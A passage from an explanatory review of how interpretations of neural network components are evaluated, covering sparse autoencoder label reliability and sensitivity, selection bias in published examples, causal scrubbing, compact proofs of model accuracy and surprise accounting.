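Some tests separate random dictionaries from trained ones more clearly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda edited a few latents during the name-completion task described earlier and checked whether this had the same effect as inserting the activation from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE with its decoder frozen at random did markedly worse on this test than trained SAEs. A latent's decoder direction determines the effect of editing it, so a label that accurately describes when the latent is active can still be a poor guide to what editing it will do.

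*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials, also found a clear difference between an SAE and a dictionary of random directions. It tested how well the names of 162 features from each dictionary predicted the features' activity, and 46% of the SAE names passed, against 20% of the names for random directions. The random dictionary had no trained encoder, which may partly explain the wider gap.

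### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and set the number of active latents to match. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the top-k design recovered 43%.

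Missing rare features adds little to an SAE's loss, but an SAE can also miss features when all of them are equally common. In one such test, one design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while top-k recovered 99.9% of them.

The experiment doesn't test labels directly, because the artificial features have no names, but it supports the earlier point that a good reconstruction doesn't make a dictionary meaningful. The top-k design's advantage may not carry over to real networks, because partly frozen top-k SAEs again came close to fully trained ones on Gemma's activations.

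### The same latent can get a different score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, an ICML 2026 paper, measured how much scores depend on the scoring procedure. They took about 250 latents per experiment from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents).

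A value near 1 means that latents keep their own scores when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means that the differences between latents are mostly noise. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0.) The results for Apertus-8B were:

| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
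| Model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples from the same texts changed them almost completely. On most measures, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" latents from a single run is therefore picking largely at random.

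Some changes in score between collections are legitimate, because a latent for computer code may have no clear meaning in Wikipedia articles. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text. Small samples may cause some of the noise. Each collection had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 100,000 would have had about three examples.

Averaging over several draws would help. If a single draw has reliability r, the average of m draws has reliability

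mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With the detection value of 0.07, a researcher would need about 40 draws to reach 0.75, a value van der Ben and colleagues regard as good. Few projects could make that many draws for every latent in a large dictionary.

Averages over many latents are much more stable. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. If the same threshold applied to the study with random parts, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 would be reliable, though small.

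### Does the latent respond whenever it should?

Even a reliable detection score can miss an important kind of error. If a latent is labelled "watermelons" but does not activate on half of all mentions of watermelons, the test will seldom reveal the mismatch, because few of the random non-activating passages mention watermelons.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this directly. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, without any description of the latent, and had it write ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The test used an SAE with about a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

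Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Because each latent was tested on only ten texts, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent that really responds to 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but it would almost never score 0.2 or less.

The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the researchers had human judges check them. The judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine activating texts. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents. One possible cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of the expected one on some texts.

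The 6% applies only to the 2,061 latents that Tian and colleagues kept from an initial 10,000. They dropped latents with too few examples and those that often stopped responding when the passages were shortened, so rare latents and latents that depend on long contexts are largely missing. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, so the extra latents that reduce reconstruction error may have less dependable labels.

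### Why a label failed

A researcher who finds a bad label needs to know whether to rewrite it or give up on the latent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool to help experts decide. For each of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, it shows 20 activating passages, descriptions by three language models, and three scores for each description. Three experts labelled some latents by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the rest:

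| Diagnosis | Share of latents, by expert |
|---|---|
| The descriptions fit | 45–51% |
| The latent has no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| The descriptions miss a pattern in spelling or form | 0.4–7% |
| The descriptions miss a shared topic or context | 1.5–4.5% |
| Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

The last category extends the idea of absorption. One latent responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own latent. An expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two latents.

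All three experts attributed most failures to the latents rather than the descriptions. If they are right, better prompts would fix relatively few labels. However, each expert gave a final diagnosis by hand to only about 100 latents, so the percentages depend heavily on the classifiers. To check the results, one of the researchers worked with a language model to make a reference set of 233 latents. Agreement with this set across the five categories, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60–0.65 for the experts' own judgments but only 0.23–0.29 for the classifiers' judgments. Combining all three experts gave 0.62. The reference set contained many difficult cases and itself relied on judgment.

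An automatic rule based on the scores alone wrongly put 58% of incoherent latents in the "descriptions fit" category. The rule had a lenient cut-off, and a stricter one would probably have let fewer through but rejected some good descriptions. The experts' combined manual and automatic labels caught 67–87% of the incoherent latents but also rejected many descriptions labelled as good in the reference set.

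### Limiting the share of false discoveries

When researchers test thousands of latents, some will look meaningful by luck. If 10,000 latents had nothing to do with sentiment and each had a 5% chance of passing a test for it, about 500 would pass.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the expected share of false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents, but is generated without using the labels the researcher wants to predict. A classifier then receives all the latents and all their knockoffs, and each latent gets the statistic

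W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore indicates how many useless ones are above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in an SAE on Pythia-70M and looked for those relevant to the sentiment of 4,096 film-review excerpts. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative values.

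The 10% limit on false discoveries depends on a good statistical model of the latents. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian model, but latent values can't be negative and are often exactly zero, so the true share of false discoveries could exceed 10%. Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of latents that weren't selected carry no relevant signal. This is too strong, because a useful latent can go unselected if the test misses it or if another latent carries the same information.

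The method also tests a latent's relevance to a task, not the accuracy of its label. One of the 129 latents could have the label "positive reviews" but respond to exclamation marks, if these are more common in positive reviews. Researchers could still borrow the practice of stating an acceptable error rate for a whole set of labels before choosing which ones to publish.

### Labels with degrees of confidence

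A label can also make stronger or weaker claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, shown here for a latent labelled "weekdays":

| Level | What the researcher claims |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activations contain some information about weekdays |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, can read that information accurately |
| Identification | The latent's direction is the network's own direction for weekdays |
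| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causal deployment | Changing the latent changes the model's behaviour through the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation correctly predicts experiments it was not fitted to |

A good detection score supports only the first level. If the description predicts when the latent is active, the activations contain some information about the thing described. Finding the latent again in a second training run gives some support to identification, and editing it can support causal deployment. Shi and colleagues stress that evidence for a later level doesn't necessarily establish all the earlier ones.

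Neuroscientists often split EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, into components with an unsupervised method called independent component analysis. ICLabel, a tool that Pion-Tonachini, Kreutz-Delgado and Makeig published in 2019, gives each component seven probabilities that add up to 1, one each for brain, muscle, eye, heart, power-line interference, noise from a single electrode, and "other". Someone cleaning a recording might remove only components with at least a 90% probability of coming from the eyes, and leave doubtful ones for inspection. The "other" class is for components with no recognisable source, which would otherwise have to be forced into one of the named classes.

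SAE labels are harder to treat this way because they are free text. Nobody has a complete list of the possible meanings over which to spread the probabilities. Researchers could instead give the probability that a particular description would pass a defined check, and use a short list of diagnoses like those of Kim and colleagues for the rest. A hypothetical entry might contain:

- the description, "names of weekdays", and the model, layer and texts it applies to
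- the detection score averaged over several draws, with near misses such as names of months among the test passages
- the sensitivity, say 8 of 10 new texts, with a 95% interval of roughly 49–94%
- the number of retrained SAEs in which the latent recurred
- the level of claim, here "representation", with a note that nobody has tested the effect of changing the latent
- a 75% probability that independent experts would accept the description.

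For a latent without a description, the entry would record whether people had looked and found no pattern or had not looked at all.

The 75% rating would be informative only if it were calibrated, meaning that about three-quarters of the labels with that rating were acceptable. There appears to be no published calibration test for the labels of neural network components. Van der Ben and colleagues measured whether scores are consistent, but not whether they are correct. Chanin could not check the automated score against known features, because the artificial features used for the other measures have no meaning that can be put into words.

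Researchers could feasibly run a basic test by choosing labels at random, having independent experts judge them without seeing the stated confidence, and comparing that confidence with the experts' judgments. Estimating the acceptance rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 250 labels if the true rate were 80%. The reference set for *DECODE* was close to that size and took about eight hours to build, though a calibration test would need several judges and a random sample. The test would show only whether the stated confidence predicts expert agreement, and experts can agree on a wrong description.

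## Do the published examples represent the whole decomposition?

Published examples usually don't represent the whole decomposition. Researchers choose which components to show, which inputs to show for each one, and which prompts and models to write up, and each choice tends to favour clear results. A chosen example can prove that something exists, but readers can't tell how common it is unless they know how many candidates there were.

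### Which components appear?

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) puts the usual number of latents at 100,000 to 10 million per model. A paper can show only a few of them, and enough latents could look coherent by chance alone to fill those examples. If a dictionary had 16,384 meaningless latents and 1% of them looked coherent by chance, it would contain about 164 convincing but false examples.

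This doesn't mean that most published examples are false. That depends on how many latents really are meaningful (the table assumes that all of those look coherent):

| Meaningful share of the dictionary | Meaningful latents | Meaningless latents that look coherent | False share of coherent-looking latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 164 | 100% |
| 1% | 164 | 162 | 50% |
| 50% | 8,192 | 82 | 1% |

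A page of ten hand-picked examples could look the same in all three cases. It shows only that at least ten latents, or 0.06% of the dictionary, look coherent. If the researchers had drawn the ten at random and all of them looked coherent, readers could be 95% confident that at least 74% of all the latents in the dictionary do too.

A further test reduces the number of latents that pass by chance, provided that passing one test by chance doesn't make passing the other more likely. If 1% of the 164 also passed a steering test by chance, only one or two would be left. But the number grows with the size of the dictionary. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 12 million active latents, so at the same rates 120,000 meaningless latents would pass one test and 1,200 would pass both.

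Labels can also be wrong for latents chosen because they are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) took a dictionary of about 131,000 latents and examined the most predictive one for each of their classification datasets. Some automatic descriptions fitted the task, but others were wrong, and some latents seemed unrelated to the dataset's subject.

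### Which inputs appear for each component?

Papers usually illustrate a component with the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) showed that such examples can support a confident but wrong description, which they called an interpretability illusion. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they ranked sentences from four collections of text by how strongly each one activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model.

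The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events and began with dates, while those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

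Two annotators also looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. A pattern counted if at least three of the ten sentences matched it. Both annotators found one in 80% of the lists of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the lists of top sentences for random directions and 14% of the lists drawn at random. If 82% of meaningless latents looked coherent, the dictionary of 16,384 would yield about 13,400 false examples instead of 164.

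Random directions showed patterns partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to be similar. Suppose a neuron's activation is the first of two coordinates. In one collection, questions about songs lie at (3, 4) and questions about cooking at (1, 0). In another, sentences with dates lie at (3, −4) and sentences about geography at (1, 0). The neuron's top examples are all about songs in the first collection and all contain dates in the second, but the first coordinate doesn't stand for either.

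SAE latents avoid part of this problem because they are usually inactive on most text, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence and so always has ten top sentences. But a latent's weaker activations may still not fit its description, as the intruder tests suggested.

Bricken and colleagues measured how often the label "Arabic script" fits the activations of one latent. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the label is informative at every activation level. But it is wrong for three-quarters of the weakest activations, and a list of top examples would not show this.

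Templeton and colleagues found the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each latent, their paper shows examples from the 20 inputs that activated it most, with links to larger random sets. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the matching text). Strong activations fitted the descriptions well, and weaker ones less well. The best-known latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A latent for transport infrastructure responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

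They suggested that the model might use a weak activation to represent low confidence or something related to the main concept. They also suggested that the dictionary might have separated the concepts badly, or that the description might be slightly wrong. The explanation matters for the remainder because a broader description would cover weak activations that mark related ideas, but no description will fit all of the latent's activity if the dictionary is at fault.

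Both teams argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's output most. This is well supported for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where a latent's effect is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that the argument is partly heuristic for larger models. Weak activations could also matter in combination if they far outnumber strong ones.

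If a language model wrote a latent's description from its top examples, printing those examples beside it shows that the summary is sensible, but not that it fits other examples. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore class a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is selected activating examples. They ask for correct predictions on new examples, including some where the latent should stay off. The strongest evidence in their scheme also includes near misses and shows that the description doesn't fit similar latents equally well.

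### Which prompts and models appear?

Studies that trace a whole computation usually present a few prompts in detail. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin", the graph showed an intermediate step representing Texas. When the researchers replaced the latents for Texas with those for California, the model output "Sacramento".

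"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It describes the published cases as successes and a biased sample, and adds that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Most attempts to use the method did not produce explanations like the one for Dallas. Disclosing this is unusually candid, and without the disclosure a reader of the case studies could assume that such explanations are typical.

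The reported fraction of successful prompts doesn't show how often the method would succeed on other prompts. The researchers didn't say how many prompts they had tried, and they said the fraction was difficult to quantify precisely. Ten successes out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate from 14% to 40%, while 100 out of 400 would narrow this to 21–29%. Even those ranges assume that the prompts are a random sample of some larger set. Researchers tend to try prompts they expect to be interesting or tractable, so the rate for ordinary text could be higher or lower.

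The researchers also judged for themselves whether a graph was "satisfying". Readers can find a graph satisfying even if it is wrong, and a correct graph can be too complicated to satisfy anyone. To reduce the risk of accepting a wrong graph, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of latents before measuring the effects of changing those latents. This kept the results from influencing the labels, but it didn't affect which prompts they selected.

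A failure can also have more than one explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming poems, it often activated latents for a possible rhyming word before starting the line. The researchers found such latents in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder had no latent for the planned word or the model had not planned. Readers who saw only the successful poem would not know that planning was missing from about half of the graphs. Even with that figure, they could not tell how often the model plans.

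The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study that used sentiment circuits to improve how well Gemma 2 2B classified film reviews. On a 100-point scale, the score rose by 37.2 points with one prompt template and by 3.0 with another. A paper that reported only one of these results would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about how much the improvement depends on the template.

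Researchers also choose which dictionary to analyse. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 latents, which recovered 79% of the loss, while their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They published the latents of all 90 dictionaries they trained, so readers can check whether the chosen one is unusual.

### Random samples and blinded ratings

Bricken and colleagues said they had cherry-picked the latents they analysed in most detail because these were easier to test. To check whether the typical latent was also interpretable, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on the strongest activations, they divided each one's range of activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from across the range, and rated each interval separately. They rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, and considered a latent quite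 interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons.

This design does not measure how often the description fits across all activations, because weak activations can be far more common than strong ones. Suppose 90% of a latent's activations fall in the lowest interval, where the description fits 25% of the time, and it fits 98% of the time in each of the other ten intervals. The description then fits 91% of the time when averaged over intervals, but only 32% when averaged over activations. The gap would be smaller for the Arabic latent, whose description fitted 81% of all active tokens. Reporting both averages would show readers whether the good result comes from the rare, strong activations.

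The rating was also slow, which is why the sample is small, and the rater had helped write the paper. To assess more latents, the team used a language model. In one test, it was given only a description of a latent, based on the texts that activate it, and had to predict which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence because the descriptions were based on inputs and the test was about outputs.

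Templeton and colleagues likewise compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found that the latents were significantly more interpretable on average. The comparison is fair, but latents can be more interpretable than neurons without most of them having a good explanation.

Random samples can also miss rare kinds of latent. If 0.1% of the latents in a dictionary of 34 million were of some unusual type, there would be 34,000 of them, but a random sample of 100 latents would contain none about 90% of the time. Estimating the typical latent's quality and searching for unusual latents therefore require different samples.

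Raters can be too generous or too strict, and adding examples with known answers helps detect this. When Tian and colleagues had people check their generated texts, they mixed in 24 real examples and 16 texts written for other latents. The raters called all 16 unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't accepting everything.

Public browsers let readers draw their own samples. Bricken and colleagues' browser can sort latents randomly or by importance, and the AlphaZero researchers put their full set of factors online. But a browser doesn't record which components the researchers inspected before choosing their examples, and readers who look only at each component's top inputs can be misled by the same illusion.

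### Is the charge of cherry-picking fair?

Casper (2024) criticised Templeton and colleagues' paper in *EIS XIII*, published the same day. Casper called the experiments brilliant but argued that the paper, like much prominent work in the field, relied on illustrative examples and cherry-picked proofs of concept. Casper also objected that the paper left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, including the BERT study, although its methods seemed prone to such illusions, and that some of its claims were too general, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models".

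Casper's main concern was practical use. The paper had shown that changing a latent could change the model's behaviour, but not that SAEs were better than existing methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. The researchers had found interesting latents and then shown the effects of changing them. In a reply to a comment, Casper proposed a fairer test, in which researchers would choose a set of changes in advance, use the SAE to make them, and compare the results with those of other methods. Choosing the changes first would stop researchers from picking the ones their latents happen to produce.

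The best defence of publishing selected examples is that one good example is enough to show that something exists. When Templeton and colleagues presented their first four latents, they said they only aimed to show that interpretable latents exist, and that the four were not meant to be representative. At the time, nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model. A commenter on Casper's post added that outside researchers could run many of the missing tests themselves, but not the experiment on Claude.

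This defence works only if the published example is genuine, and in a large dictionary, coherent top-activating texts alone don't establish that. The Golden Gate Bridge latent has much better support. It responded to the opening of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and to images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers increased its activation, the model described itself as the bridge. A meaningless latent would be very unlikely to pass all these tests by luck.

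Cherry-picking is therefore a weak objection to the claim that such latents exist. It is a much stronger objection to the general claim that SAEs produce interpretable latents, which readers could take to mean that most latents are interpretable. The random comparison in the same paper supports only the weaker claim that latents are more interpretable than neurons. Automated scores alone can't show that most latents are interpretable, because Heap and colleagues found that latents from untrained networks can score about as well as those from trained ones.

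The comments on Casper's post also show why browsers are useful. One commenter used the paper's browser to examine a latent for dangerous AI and found closely related text among its weakest activations, including a line about destroying all other technology. The commenter admitted cherry-picking that example too. The example shows that a weak activation can accompany a clear case of the concept, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

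### What should a study count?

There appears to be no published checklist for reporting how researchers selected their components, inputs and prompts. Lin and Liu (2026) make the closest proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, which concerns causal claims. They want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

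They examined ten papers, including both monosemanticity papers, and found that none had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they couldn't tell whether the full texts had such a section. Their proposal would clarify what an experiment on one latent can establish, but a paper could follow it completely without saying how many latents the researchers had looked at.

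A few counts and descriptions would cover most of what is missing:

| Selection | What readers need to know | What a published study gave |
|---|---|---|
| Components | How many the method learned, how many were active, how many people or models examined, how many they could explain, and how they chose the ones shown | Bricken and colleagues: 4,096 learned, of which they excluded 168 dead and 292 extremely rare latents |
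| Inputs | The collection of texts, the range of activation strengths, and how many examples came from each part of it | Templeton and colleagues: examples from the top 20 inputs, plus ratings of about 1,000 activations for each of four latents |
| Prompts and models | How many the researchers tried, how they chose them, and what counted as success | Lindsey and colleagues: success on about a quarter, with no total |

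Papers should count excluded latents separately because the share excluded can vary between dictionaries. Tian and colleagues' filters removed 51% of latents from dictionaries with about 65,000 entries and 79% from those with about a million. Their averages for the larger dictionaries therefore cover a smaller and more selected share of the latents.

How researchers select latents matters as much as how many they can explain. Suppose they examine 200 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 and can explain 150, or 75%. If they drew the 200 at random, they could expect to explain roughly 69–81% of the whole dictionary by the same standard. If they chose the 200 because they looked promising, they would learn almost nothing about the other 16,184.

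## Can the unexplained part be given a bound or a price?

Researchers can put a bound or a price on what an explanation leaves out, but guarantees that cover every input have been informative only for very small models or single layers. Methods that need less computation use averages or assumptions about the unexplained part.

### Randomising what should not matter

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an explanation by randomising everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. Suppose a model receives three numbers and should answer "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C doesn't matter. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the researchers can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because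 the first number is greater than 3 in both. They can replace C's activation with one from any input. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making every replacement the explanation permits, and then measures the model's performance.

The replacements come from real inputs, so each component still receives the kind of activation it normally does, which zeros or averages would not ensure. The score resembles loss recovered, with 100% set at the original model's loss and 0% at the loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

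For a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced, three versions of an explanation scored 72–88%, and the most detailed version scored lowest. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. For a two-layer model that continues repeated patterns in text, the first explanation scored 35%. Adding pathways it had missed raised the score to 86%.

An explanation can score highly and still be incomplete, because some components suppress the behaviour and randomising them improves performance. If an explanation omits one component that lowers performance by 10 points and another that raises it by 10, the two errors cancel. The test also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the chosen dataset.

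Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed several explanations of toy models.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof can replace the average over sampled inputs with a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could check every one. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

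The researchers then looked for shorter proofs, using what they had learned about how the models work. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. Each proof is a calculation on the model's weights that gives a lower bound on the model's true accuracy, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations.

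One proof uses the fact that a model of this design must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, namely ones with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number. The proof therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. A shorter proof avoids checking them by grouping small numbers and assuming the worst case within each group.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
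|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without one insight about the model | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column directly measures the remainder by counting the free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions about the model's structure. Checking every input requires no understanding of the model, so a proof that does only this leaves everything unexplained.

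The bottom two rows show how understanding tightens a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms, y and −y + w, where y lies between −5 and 5 and w between −0.5 and 0.5. Taking the worst case of each term separately gives −5 − 5.5 = −10.5, which is far too pessimistic because y can't be −5 in one term and 5 in the other. A researcher who knows that the second term depends mostly on y can group the y parts first. They cancel, leaving only w, so the worst case is −0.5.

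The 70.2% bound doesn't mean that the model is wrong on the other 29.8% of inputs. The proof simply can't rule out errors there.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

In an experiment, researchers can replace the unexplained parts of a model with averages or random samples, but in a proof they have to assume that those parts take the most damaging values possible. This assumption weakens the bound they can prove when the unexplained parts are what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, meaning small deviations with no pattern anyone can describe.

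Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1 at random, and the right answer leads by 30. The effects typically add up to about 10 in either direction, and they cancel the lead only about 0.2% of the time. In the worst case they add up to 100 against the right answer, so a proof that uses only their number and size can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

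In the models that find the largest number, one pattern in the attention calculation was about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the whole calculation by that pattern caused little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix in the calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would have let them show that the errors don't build up, but it would also have made the proof longer. They suspect that such errors often stay small for no reason that can be explained briefly.

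### From toy tasks towards language models

Later work extended the proofs to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a model that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its MLP approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. This let them bound the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

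Proofs can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Two earlier papers gave different explanations of networks trained to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful accuracy bound from either explanation. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, with a check that ran three times as fast as trying every input. For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong or the proof may be too loose.

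All of these proofs relied on people working out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for building a proof from a crosscoder, here one that covers several layers. If ε is the largest possible error after a layer, then

ε(this layer) ≤ K × ε(previous layer) + t,

where K is the most the layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error it adds. With K = 2 and t = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer and 102.3 after ten, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

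The researchers tried the procedure on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. To bound t in an MLP, they kept only the largest latent's contribution to each neuron and counted the others as error. That latent supplied 30% of the total on average. A training penalty raised its share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, and the researchers write that the procedure can't yet be applied to frontier models.

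Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the reconstruction error instead of the model's accuracy. They take a sentence, replace words with synonyms, and enclose the resulting activations at one layer in a continuous region. A verifier proves that no entry of the SAE's error exceeds some limit δ anywhere in that region. An attack that searches the region for large errors gives a lower bound on δ.

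For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified limit was typically below 1, which is about as much as the activations themselves changed under such rewording. Both the certified limit and the errors found by the attack grew in later layers. Retraining the SAE at layer 6 with the verifier in the loop cut the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest latents were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after rewording. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of single-word rewordings.

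The researchers also certified SAEs and transcoders for larger open models, including Llama 3.2 1B, but only one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the region for each layer must contain everything the previous layer could produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small.

### Paying for an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mathematical explanations of neural networks, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large models. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes treating anything without known structure as random, and revising the estimate if someone later finds structure. People reason this way when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. Such an estimate came much closer than the proofs did to the true accuracy of the models that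 find the largest number.

An explanation that isn't a proof needs some other measure of quality, and ARC suggests

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have 10 bits. The first term charges for every detail of the explanation that could have been otherwise. The second charges for whatever remains unlikely even if the explanation is true. Suppose a model's behaviour has 100 bits of surprise and two explanations each reduce this to 30:

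| Explanation | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Short | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Long | 80 | 30 | 110 |

The short explanation saves 50 bits. The long one accounts for the behaviour equally well but requires 10 bits more than having no explanation. An explanation that accounts for the behaviour this well is worth having only if it takes fewer than 70 bits.

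ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise, one per input. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate is true for three-quarters of random inputs, so 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, of surprise remain. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other half, so one of them must always be true. This explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

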